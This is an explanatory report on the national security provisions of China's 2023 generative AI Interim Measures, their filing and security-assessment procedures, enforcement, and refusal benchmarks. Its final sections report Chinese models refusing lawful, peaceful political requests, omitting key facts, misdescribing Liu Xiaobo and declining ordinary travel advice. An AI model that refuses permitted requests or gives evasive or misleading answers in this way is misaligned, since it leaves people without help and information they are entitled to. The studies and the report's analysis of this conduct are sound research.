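# National security provisions in China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI

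## What the rules say about national security and content

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), or Interim Measures, are the country's first regulation devoted to generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them on 10 July 2023 with six other bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministries of education, of science and technology, of industry and information technology, and of public security, and the National Radio and Television Administration. They took effect on 15 August 2023. They bind "providers", the organisations or individuals that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, a company is a provider even if it offers its model only through a programming interface,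 for others to build on. Users have obligations too, because Article 4, which lists the banned content, covers both the "provision and use" of these services.

"National security" has a very broad official meaning in China. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party, proposed a "holistic approach to national security" on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central Commission for National Security. The government's white paper *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025) lists twenty domains of national security, including the military, territory, food, finance, culture, data and artificial intelligence. It puts political security first and calls it the "lifeline" of national security. Political security means the security of state power and the political system, above all the Communist Party's position as the governing party, and the white paper groups ideology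 with them. It also calls for stopping non-political risks before they become political ones. The government denies that this amounts to "over-securitization", but under this definition a chatbot's answer about the Party's history can be a national security matter.

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so an English reader cannot tell from the translated word alone whether a clause is about malfunction, sabotage or political stability. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets out criteria for assessing these services. The committee's own English title uses "security". The translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety", and explain in a note that the document mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather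 than deliberate abuse or sabotage. The *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), which the CAC released in April 2023, encourages "secure and reliable" software in its English translation, while the English version of the final Interim Measures has "safe and reliable" for the same Chinese phrase.

### Three layers of regulation

The Interim Measures build on two earlier regulations, both still in force. The older one took effect on 1 March 2022 and governs recommendation algorithms, the software that selects, ranks and pushes what people see in news feeds, video apps and online shops. In the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, Article 2 already includes "generative or synthetic–type" algorithms. Article 1 lists national security among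 the regulation's purposes. Article 6 forbids companies to use their algorithms for activities that harm national security and requires them to "uphold mainstream value orientations". The regulation's lasting addition was a procedure for services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation (the public-opinion test). Providers of these services must enter the details of their algorithms in a CAC filing system and carry out a security assessment.

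The second layer is the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), in force since 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. It covers deepfakes, and the definition in Article 23 also mentions question-and-answer dialogue, so it includes chatbots. The provisions require companies to verify users' real identities, review both what users enter and what the system generates, and keep a library of features for recognising illegal content. Article 6 bans any use that endangers "national security and interests" or harms the image of the nation. Article 15 requires suppliers of tools that can generate objects or scenes touching on national security or the nation's image to assess the tools' security themselves or hire a professional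 body to do so.

The Interim Measures regulate more of a model's development than the deep synthesis provisions, which had a single short article on training data. Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, take steps to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and give the people who label it clear rules and training. They must also retrain a model that has produced illegal content. For filing rules, Article 17 refers to the 2022 recommendation provisions.

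### The labelling duty

All three sets of rules require labels on synthetic content, and a separate regulation on labeling has since been issued. Under Article 9 of the recommendation provisions, a platform that finds unlabeled synthetic material must label it before passing it on. The deep synthesis provisions put the main burden on the company that generates the content. Article 16 requires a technical mark that does not interfere with use. Article 17 requires a conspicuous label where the output might confuse or mislead the public, as with programs that converse like a person, imitated voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. Nobody may remove either kind of mark. Article 12 of the Interim Measures refers providers to the deep synthesis provisions and adds no further labeling requirements.

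The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) set out the detailed labelling rules. They took effect on 1 September 2025 after a six-month grace period (Qiao, *China's New AI Content Labeling Rules Take Effect*, 2025). The measures specify where the visible label goes, for example on the opening screen of a video. The hidden label sits in the file's metadata and holds the provider's name or code and a reference number for the item. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers whether an item is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. Users must declare synthetic content when they post it. A provider may supply a copy without the visible label if the user asks, provided that the user agreement states the user's responsibilities and the provider keeps the logs for at least six months. The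 CAC released a mandatory national standard for the technical format alongside the measures, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025).

Compliance has been patchy. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), which covers nearly ten months of enforcement, notes that a screenshot strips the metadata. Its spot checks in early June 2026 still found many plainly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and the social platform Rednote, while human writers and artists complained that platforms had flagged their work as synthetic. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina sells label-free output to paying customers. The spot checks don't establish a compliance rate, but they show that unlabelled videos were still circulating after repeated enforcement campaigns.

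### The security clauses

Under Article 1, the purposes of the Interim Measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, to "preserve national security and the societal public interest", and to protect the rights of citizens and organisations. A purpose clause imposes no duties, but it matters when officials have to interpret the clauses that do.

The most important of these is Article 4(1). It requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, the official list of values that the Party promotes, and it bans several kinds of content. The Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), first lists incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. It then lists content that endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image, and content that incites separatism or undermines national unity and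 social stability. Terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "false and harmful information" come after these. The list ends with content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit, so on its face the article mostly applies old prohibitions to a new technology. Article 22 defines generative AI technology, provider and user, but the Interim Measures do not define national security or harm to the nation's image. Because these terms are vague, providers have had to look to the TC260 criteria for something they could test against.

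Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content". If a company's chatbot writes a forbidden sentence, the law treats the company as the producer of that sentence, whatever the user did to elicit it. This is a heavy burden because nobody can fully predict what a model will write, and it gives companies a reason to have their models refuse whole subjects.

Article 14 then lays down what a provider must do on discovering illegal content. It must

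1. stop generating and transmitting the content, and remove it;
2. correct the fault, by retraining the model or by other means;
3. report the matter to the authorities.

Under the article's second paragraph, a provider that finds someone using the service for illegal activities must warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or terminate the service. It must also keep the records and report the case. Because the article refers to illegal activities in general, the duty covers political offences as well as fraud.

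Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections. Officials can require a provider to explain the source, size and types of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work, and the provider must supply technical and data support. Inspectors must keep state secrets, trade secrets and personal information confidential. Under Article 20, if a service offered to mainland users from abroad breaks Chinese law, the CAC notifies the relevant bodies, which are to take "technical measures and other necessary measures". These can include blocking the service, which gives the CAC a remedy against a foreign company with no office or assets in China.

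Article 6 addresses another national security concern, dependence on foreign technology. It encourages independent innovation in algorithms, frameworks, chips and supporting software, and the adoption of "safe and reliable" chips, software, tools, computing power and data. Because the article only encourages these things, a provider that runs its model on imported chips does not breach it. The April draft referred to giving priority to secure software, tools, computing and data, but the final version removed the reference to priority and added chips.

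These rules apply only to services for the public. Article 2 exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to people in mainland China. The Interim Measures therefore place no duties on a laboratory training a model of any size, a bank using one for internal paperwork, or a Chinese company serving only customers abroad. Whether the Measures apply depends on who is offered the service, regardless of the model's capability. This fits a regulation concerned with what the public reads and sees, but it also leaves out dangerous models that have not been released.

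### From the April draft to the July text

The April draft was stricter in several respects. Cai (2023), in *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*, an article-by-article comparison for the law firm Zhong Lun, sets the two versions side by side. These are the changes that matter most for providers:

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Names research and development | Exempts work not offered to the mainland public |
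| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that meet the public-opinion test |
| Output | "Shall be true and accurate" | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure truth and accuracy | Effective measures to improve them |
| Users' real names | Provider must require them | No such clause |
| Illegal output | Retraining within three months | Prompt action, retraining and a report to the authorities |
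| Fine set by the measures | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |
| Foreign services | No separate article | Blocking under Article 20 |

Cai attributes the more restrained duties in the final text to the state's wish to encourage AI and give companies a safe but relaxed environment. The change to the accuracy requirements supports this explanation. No developer in 2023 could have guaranteed that a language model's output was true, so a rule requiring this would have put every provider in breach from the first day. The scope also changed, though perhaps less than the English translation of the draft suggests. The draft's Chinese wording can be read as covering research and development only where it leads to a public service, and the final text removed the ambiguity.

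Some of the other concessions matter less than they seem. *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (Library of Congress, 2023) lists the real-name clause among the deletions, but the deep synthesis provisions, which apply to chatbots, already required identity checks. It also lists the sentence that made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources, but Article 7 still requires them to use data from lawful sources. A provider that discovers illegal output no longer has a three-month deadline, but it must now act promptly and report itself.

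Although the drafters generally softened the text, they added national security to Article 1. Neither commentary explains why. Cai's table marks the article as "adjusted", and the Library of Congress quotes the new purposes without comment. The drafters were probably restoring the usual wording, which the April draft had left out, since the recommendation and deep synthesis provisions both open with almost the same words about national security and the public interest. But not all such rules use this wording, and the labelling measures of 2025 leave national security out of their first article. The Ministry of Public Security joined the CAC in issuing the final text, but this doesn't help much to explain the addition, because the ministry also co-issued the labelling measures.

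The April draft's list of banned content included subversion, separatism and terrorism, but had no general item on national security. The final Article 4(1) adds content "endangering national security and interests or harming the nation's image", close to the wording of the deep synthesis provisions. The final text also adds "social stability" to the clause on national unity and drops a ban on anything that "may upset economic order or social order". The additions are less conspicuous than the new words in Article 1, but they probably matter more in practice because they bind every provider and user, which the words in Article 1 do not.

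## How a service is filed, and what happens if it is not

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider whose service meets the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and file its algorithm. The article defines neither the test nor the assessment. It also does not mention model filing, the review that in practice determines whether a company can launch a chatbot.

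### The public-opinion test

*生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), an analysis for the law firm Han Kun, traces the test to a CAC rule of October 2017 on online news services. In November 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security extended it to internet services in general, through security assessment provisions that are still in force. Article 2 of these provisions covers forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat). It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity.

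Under Article 3, the company carries out the assessment itself and is responsible for the result. It must do an assessment when it launches such a service or adds such a function, when new technology or a jump in user numbers greatly changes the service's influence on opinion, when the spread of illegal content shows that existing safeguards are failing, or when the police or the CAC demand one in writing.

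A chatbot fits this list badly because it answers one person in private, while most of the listed services let people address each other. Xie and Zhao nevertheless advise companies to read the test broadly. In their experience, a service may meet it if its direct or indirect audience is open and unspecified, or if users can comment, leave messages or post. Almost any chatbot that the public can sign up for would then qualify. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, objects that the recommendation provisions set the same test without explaining it, so companies have to borrow the 2018 list and may dispute with officials what needs filing.

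Xie and Zhao read "to the public" just as broadly. A developer that sells only to businesses may count as serving the public if a client uses its model in a customer-service bot. A trial version with enough users may also count, as may a product that merely wraps another company's model.

The term "security assessment" was also ambiguous when the Interim Measures took effect. The CAC had its own assessment, the police received the 2018 reports through a separate online platform, and the industry ministry ran a third scheme for telecoms companies. A generative AI provider could be subject to all three. The CAC had not yet issued detailed guidance for generative AI, and TC260's criteria filled that gap in 2024.

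### Three procedures

Companies now deal with three procedures, which the Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out for local applicants.

| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Providers that meet the public-opinion test, and suppliers of deep synthesis technology | Providers of generative AI services that meet the test | Providers of applications that meet the test and directly call a filed model |
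| Where | The CAC's online filing system | The provincial CAC, then the national CAC | The local CAC |
| Main documents | Signed undertaking, account of the company's algorithm security arrangements, self-assessment report, text for publication | Filing form, security assessment report, service agreement, privacy policy, annotation rules, blocked keywords, test questions | As for model filing, without the security assessment report |
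| What the applicant receives | An algorithm filing number | A model filing number | A launch number |

Algorithm filing is largely paperwork. The company submits its own details and, once officials approve them, enters details of the algorithm and the products that use it. Article 24 of the recommendation provisions lets the company file up to ten working days after the service starts. The CAC then has thirty working days to decide, though Xie and Zhao found in 2023 that the process usually took two to three months because officials often asked for more documents.

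Model filing is much more demanding. The company obtains the form from the provincial CAC, runs its own assessment, and submits the documents along with access to the model's programming interface and test accounts. Some accounts have the company's moderation filter switched on and others have it off, so officials can see what the model writes without it. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. If it passes, the provincial office sends the application to the national CAC, which does its own document and technical review. A company that fails at this stage must start the filing again.

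### Three companies compared

A start-up that has trained a chatbot and wants to offer it to the public must file the algorithm online, complete a security assessment and have the model reviewed at both levels of the CAC. The Guangzhou guide does not make either filing a condition of the other, so the start-up can prepare them at the same time. After launch, it must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on the product's details page.

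A travel company builds a trip-planning app that sends users' questions to that filed chatbot model. It registers the app with the local CAC, receives a launch number and displays it. It must also file an algorithm, because the deep synthesis provisions put this duty on both the company that offers the service and the company that supplies the technology. Registration is open only to applications that call a filed model, so the travel company could no longer use this lighter process if it switched to a foreign model that nobody had filed in China.

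An insurer that uses the same model only to help its staff summarise claims needs none of the three procedures, because Article 2 exempts purely internal use. If the insurer put the tool on its website to answer policyholders' questions, it would probably face the same requirements as the travel company.

It is less clear whether the travel company also needs a security assessment. Under the Guangzhou guide, a company does not have to submit an assessment report when it registers. But in September 2026 the CAC published the case of a Jiangsu company whose two websites passed users' questions to several companies' models. The local office found that the company had not carried out the required assessment, and cited both the Interim Measures and the 2018 provisions. In *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, a commentary on Chinese data law, HexCode (2026) concludes that a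 company cannot leave compliance to the developer of the model it calls, but doubts that every such product needs an assessment. The CAC's notice does not identify the models or state whether anyone had filed them. The safer course for the travel company is to do the 2018 self-assessment anyway.

### How many services have filed

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed model filing and 955 applications had completed registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC issued such notices every two months in 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers January and February, and a matching entry covers March and April. The business news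 outlet Yicai reported that 988 services had completed filing by 30 June, in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and that another 124 did so in July and August, in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
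| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

The totals for February and April are sums of the other figures. In the first ten months of 2026, the CAC completed 497 filings and local offices completed 520 registrations, each more than in all of 2025. Registrations rose fastest, reaching nearly five times their January–February level by autumn. An enforcement campaign that began on 30 April and checked whether models had registered may explain part of the increase, as may a growing supply of filed models to build on. The figures cover only successful applicants, so they cannot show how often officials refuse a model or how many companies give up.

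The 133 filings in September and October include three services that run on mobile phones and one "human-like interactive" service, a category that comes from new rules on AI companions. The CAC's December 2025 draft of those rules defined such services as ones that simulate human personality, thinking and communication style to interact emotionally with people (Jia and Long, 2026, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*). The final measures followed in 2026 (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). The CAC lists the companion service in the same notice as ordinary chatbots, so it appears to be using the existing model filing system for both.

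### Is filing a licence?

Officials call the procedure *bei'an* (备案), which means putting something on record. Chinese administrative law distinguishes this from a licence, *xuke* (许可). Under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministry-level rules such as the Interim Measures cannot create a new licence, so if model filing is really a licence, its legal basis is doubtful.

Liu reviews the scholarly dispute over algorithm filing. Some scholars regard filing as a licence because the authorities must confirm what the company submits, and an algorithm cannot enter the market without a filing. Others see it as a notification that gives the government information it needs for later policy and enforcement. On this view, officials must accept any submission that meets the formal requirements, so the filing proves only that the company has done its paperwork and leaves it fully liable for any harm.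 A third group treats filing as an official confirmation, which grants no new right but lets users know that the state has recognised the provider.

Liu rejects all three and calls filing a "factual act", an administrative step that does not itself change anyone's rights. Officials collect and archive information, and their review is formal, so in Liu's view they are not granting permission. Liu also argues that a licence would create a barrier to market entry and hold back the technology. But the same article later recommends strict review and "hard approval" before launch, which would make filing very much like a licence.

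Liu is probably right that algorithm filing is not a licence. The ten-day deadline is better evidence for this than the arguments about legal categories, since a company that may file after launch does not need the filing in order to launch. Model filing, however, does work as a licence, because officials test the product twice and can reject it, and the CAC punishes companies that launch without an assessment. Article 17 does not forbid an unfiled model or give the CAC the power to refuse one. A defender of the official label could cite this, but it shows only how little of the procedure the text supports.

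### Penalties and enforcement

Article 21 refers to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other statutes, and sets no fines of its own. If none of these laws has a suitable penalty, the authorities can warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault by a deadline. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The article also allows for police penalties and criminal prosecution.

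An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, with fines of up to 10 million yuan for the most serious breaches. Its Article 20 covers AI. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026), a translation of a newspaper article by the legal scholar Zou Xuegeng, quotes the provision. It says the state is to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and "security supervision". Zou welcomes the provision because it puts into statute an approach that had been scattered across regulations. But the quoted passage gives companies no new duty to breach, so a fine for an AI service still has to rest on another article.

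App stores have done much of the practical enforcement, and for a small developer, removal from a store may be a more immediate threat than the penalties in Article 21. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. It told developers that they lacked the permits needed to operate in China, including one from the industry ministry, and referred them to the deep synthesis provisions. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple added a compliance page for apps distributed in mainland China. The page covers chatbots, image and video generators, and voice and face editing. Developers enter their filing information, may have to attach an agreement with the company whose technology they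 use, and can upload assessment reports. They must supply the information when they submit a new app, and have until 31 January 2027 to supply it for existing apps.

In its best-known action of 2026, the CAC announced on 28 April that it had summoned the operators of three ByteDance products over AI labelling. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) identifies the products as the video editor CapCut, the virtual-character app Catbox and Dreamina. The CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labelling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI generated content* (2026). The authorities ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised those responsible. The CAC gave no details, Reuters noted, so outsiders cannot judge whether the penalties were large enough to matter to a company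 of ByteDance's size.

Two days later the CAC began a four-month campaign against harmful AI content that also covered models' registration and safety review mechanisms, as Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports. By early September officials had dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps and 49,000 accounts, and platforms had removed over 5.6 million items, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). Huawei, Xiaomi and other phone makers re-tested apps already in their stores. The published examples involve mangled literary classics, fake disaster footage, impersonation, violence, content harmful to children, automated comment accounts and pornographic chatbots. None concerns subversion or separatism. Providers may be filtering such content out before launch, or the CAC may prefer not to publicise the cases.

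The September 2026 cases show that officials can treat a missing assessment lightly. They warned the Jiangsu company and ordered it to correct the fault and deal strictly with the staff responsible. A Sichuan company had not labelled its WeChat mini-program's output or met the assessment requirements, and officials ordered the mini-program offline. The CAC reported no fine in either case, though it reported fines in six of the eight data and cybersecurity cases in the same batch.

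The assessment duty may gain a firmer legal basis. On 3 July 2026 the CAC published a revised draft of the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services for a second round of comment, which closed on 2 August. MLex's *China seeks to rewrite internet rulebook, expand AI and platform oversight* (2026) describes the draft as a sweeping rewrite of China's basic internet rules. The existing measures date from 2000 and are a State Council regulation, which ranks above ministry rules and can create licences. An assessment duty written into them would no longer depend on the 2018 provisions and Article 17. The draft also affects the argument about names, because Article 8 would require every internet information service to obtain the telecoms regulator's approval, while non-commercial websites have so far needed only a filing under the measures. The State Council must adopt the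 revision before it can take effect. In its September cases the CAC was still citing the 2018 provisions.

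## What the security assessment tests, and what it does to models

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a security assessment but does not describe it. The *Basic Safety Requirements* (TC260-003), which TC260 published on 29 February 2024, turned this requirement into measurable tests by specifying how much illegal material a source of training data may contain, how many questions a provider must ask its model, and what share of the answers may fail. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, which would be subject to the tests, helped to draft the document, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

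The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard usually called GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and has replaced TC260-003 in practice. It does not formally withdraw the older document, but it covers the same subjects, and its introduction lists supporting filing as one of its purposes.

Neither text is binding in itself. Jia Kai, a policy scholar at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a listed drafter of TC260-003, notes in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* that it is a technical document without mandatory force. Jia also calls it the first text from a national body to give the assessment real content. The "T" in GB/T marks the 2025 standard as recommended. Providers follow both because they need a filing number. Under TC260-003, applicants submit a report based on its tests, and officials can use the document as a reference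 for judging that report. The keyword lists and test questions that companies hand over for model filing are also the ones it calls for. The compliance vendor Tech Jack Solutions points out that a recommended standard becomes an obligation in practice once the CAC relies on it.

### Screening the training data

The assessment starts with the sources of the data. Under the 2025 standard, a source can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. The provider samples each source before collecting from it, and cannot use it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy information". After collection, the provider samples the source again and applies the same limit before using the data for training. "Illegal and unhealthy" mainly means content with any of the risks in the first four rows of this table, which summarises the 31 risks that both texts list.

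| Category | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, harm to national security or the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, obscenity, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property or trade secrets, unfair competition |
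| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation, privacy or personal information |
| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in medicine, counselling or critical infrastructure |

The eight risks in the first row repeat Article 4(1) almost word for word, so TC260-003 is no clearer than the Interim Measures about what harms the nation's image. It requires each provider to write its own procedures and criteria for recognising the risks, so each company has to decide what the law's vague terms cover.

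The provider then filters all the remaining data with keywords, classification models and human spot checks. To test the result, staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, at least 96% of which must be free of all 31 risks. Software also checks at least a tenth of the collection, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. In a collection of one billion documents, the 2% failure rate this allows would leave 20 million with a listed risk.

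### Keywords and questions

The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, for filtering and testing. It should hold at least 200 for each of the eight values risks and 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks.

For testing the model, the provider builds three banks of questions and updates them monthly:

- The output bank has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each values or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others.
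- The bank of questions that the model should refuse has at least 500, with 20 or more for each values or discrimination risk.
- The bank of questions that it should answer also has at least 500. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

The last bank prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything to do with Chinese politics. The model must answer ordinary questions about the political system, and those answers must be free of the 31 risks. Specialised models have an exception. The provider of a medical chatbot, for example, can leave history out of the questions the model should answer, but must then add history to the questions it should refuse.

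The pass marks did not change between the two texts:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Change in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by staff | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks | Separate sample for each medium, such as text or images |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% free of listed risks | Separate sample for each medium |
| Output, read by staff | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks | None |
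| Output, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks | One test replaces separate keyword and classifier tests |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | None |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | None |

In both texts, "model-generated content" means what the model produces before any further processing. A provider whose model falls short of the 90% mark therefore has to change the model itself rather than add a filter.

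### What the 2025 standard changed

The main change in the 2025 standard is that the sizes of the banks, the sample sizes and the refusal rates have moved to an appendix of reference methods. The body keeps the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for output. It also requires a model to decline questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others. Taken literally, this is stricter than the appendix, which allows a 5% error rate in each direction.

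The standard also adds some duties. Question banks must cover every language and medium the service supports. Providers must check their models for backdoors, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. A model that runs on a phone or other device needs its own keyword filter and must keep safety logs. In the introduction to its English translation of the standard, CSET questions how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in China.

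The 2025 standard also omits several provisions of TC260-003. These barred training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block, made providers assess the supply chain for their chips, required services built on another company's model to use a filed one, and addressed long-term risks. Under TC260-003, providers were to suspend users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets providers set and publish their own limits.

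### A worked example

Suppose a start-up has three versions of a chatbot and runs the tests on each. These invented results show how a version can fail by refusing too little or too much:

| | Limit | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a listed risk, out of 1,000 | At most 100 | 95 | 20 | 60 |
| Refusals of forbidden questions, out of 300 | At least 285 | 276 | 299 | 290 |
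| Refusals of permitted questions, out of 300 | At most 15 | 4 | 31 | 12 |
| Result | | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Version A answers 24 questions it should have refused. If the start-up simply makes the model refuse more often, it may end up with Version B, which gives very few bad answers but refuses 31 permitted questions. Version C passes because it distinguishes between the two kinds of question.

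Because the samples are small, a provider needs some margin. A model that refuses 5% of permitted questions in the long run would exceed the limit of 15 refusals in roughly four samples out of ten. At a long-run rate of 3%, this would happen in about one sample out of fifty.

A failed test does not automatically end an application. TC260-003 let a provider report that it had only partly met the requirements, explain the failure and describe its plan to correct it. The provider could also use a different safeguard if it proved that safeguard had the same effect. The CAC decides on the application after running its own tests.

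The official tests matter because the company otherwise tests its own model, using questions and criteria it wrote itself. The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model before retesting it. A good score may therefore show only that the model can handle questions the company expected.

### How models behave

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest public counterpart to the assessment. The study put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped to draft TC260-003, produced 2,100 of the questions. The other 203 concerned China's constitution. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and their majority verdict matched that of three legal experts on 98.8% of a sample of 249.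 The experts agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Chinese models had higher average compliance than foreign models in all six categories. The gap was widest on the constitution and core socialist values, and narrow on commercial matters. But five of the 11 foreign models reached the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 complied on 98.3% of questions and GPT-5.1 on 95.7%, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 73.2% for Yi-34B, an older Chinese model.

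Frequent refusals help explain the foreign models' scores. In the baseline for a separate robustness test, foreign models refused 88.8% of questions and gave acceptable responses to 88.6%, while Chinese models refused 80.3% and gave acceptable responses to 97.0%. A refusal rarely breaks a content rule, so a model that avoids crime and hate speech can score well without being tuned to Chinese law. Cui and colleagues conclude that US and Chinese models differ less than people commonly assume, but their overall rates include many questions about discrimination, commerce and personal rights, where large political differences are unlikely.

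The difference is much larger on political questions alone. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, compared four Chinese and five US models released between 2023 and 2025. It asked each model 145 questions, 100 times each, in Chinese and English, except for Baidu's Ernie Bot, which it tested only in Chinese. The questions were drawn from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that China had censored on social media. In Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The US models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

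Pan and Xu also counted answers that left out the key facts entirely. DeepSeek did this about 22% of the time, while Baichuan and ChatGLM, at 8.3%, fell within the US models' range of 6% to 10%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

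Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked newer models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote 216 political requests and changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same activity took place in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. In English, the four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86% of the requests about China, 24% of those about the foreign country and 29% of those about the invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but not for the same petition in Chinese cities. Four US models showed the same pattern more weakly, refusing 23% of the requests about China and none about the foreign country.

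The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to mobilise people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The difference remained when requests favoured the government, with the models refusing 54% of requests to mobilise people in its favour and 24% of requests to express support. This fits an official concern with "social mobilisation", a phrase the filing rules also use to determine which services they cover.

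Refusals are rare across a broader range of subjects. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek flagged 2.5% of responses in English and 2.7% in Chinese between July and September 2025. A model can therefore refuse most requests about organising in China and still stay below the 5% limit on refusing permitted questions, especially since the provider chooses the questions and need not include one that asks for a petition.

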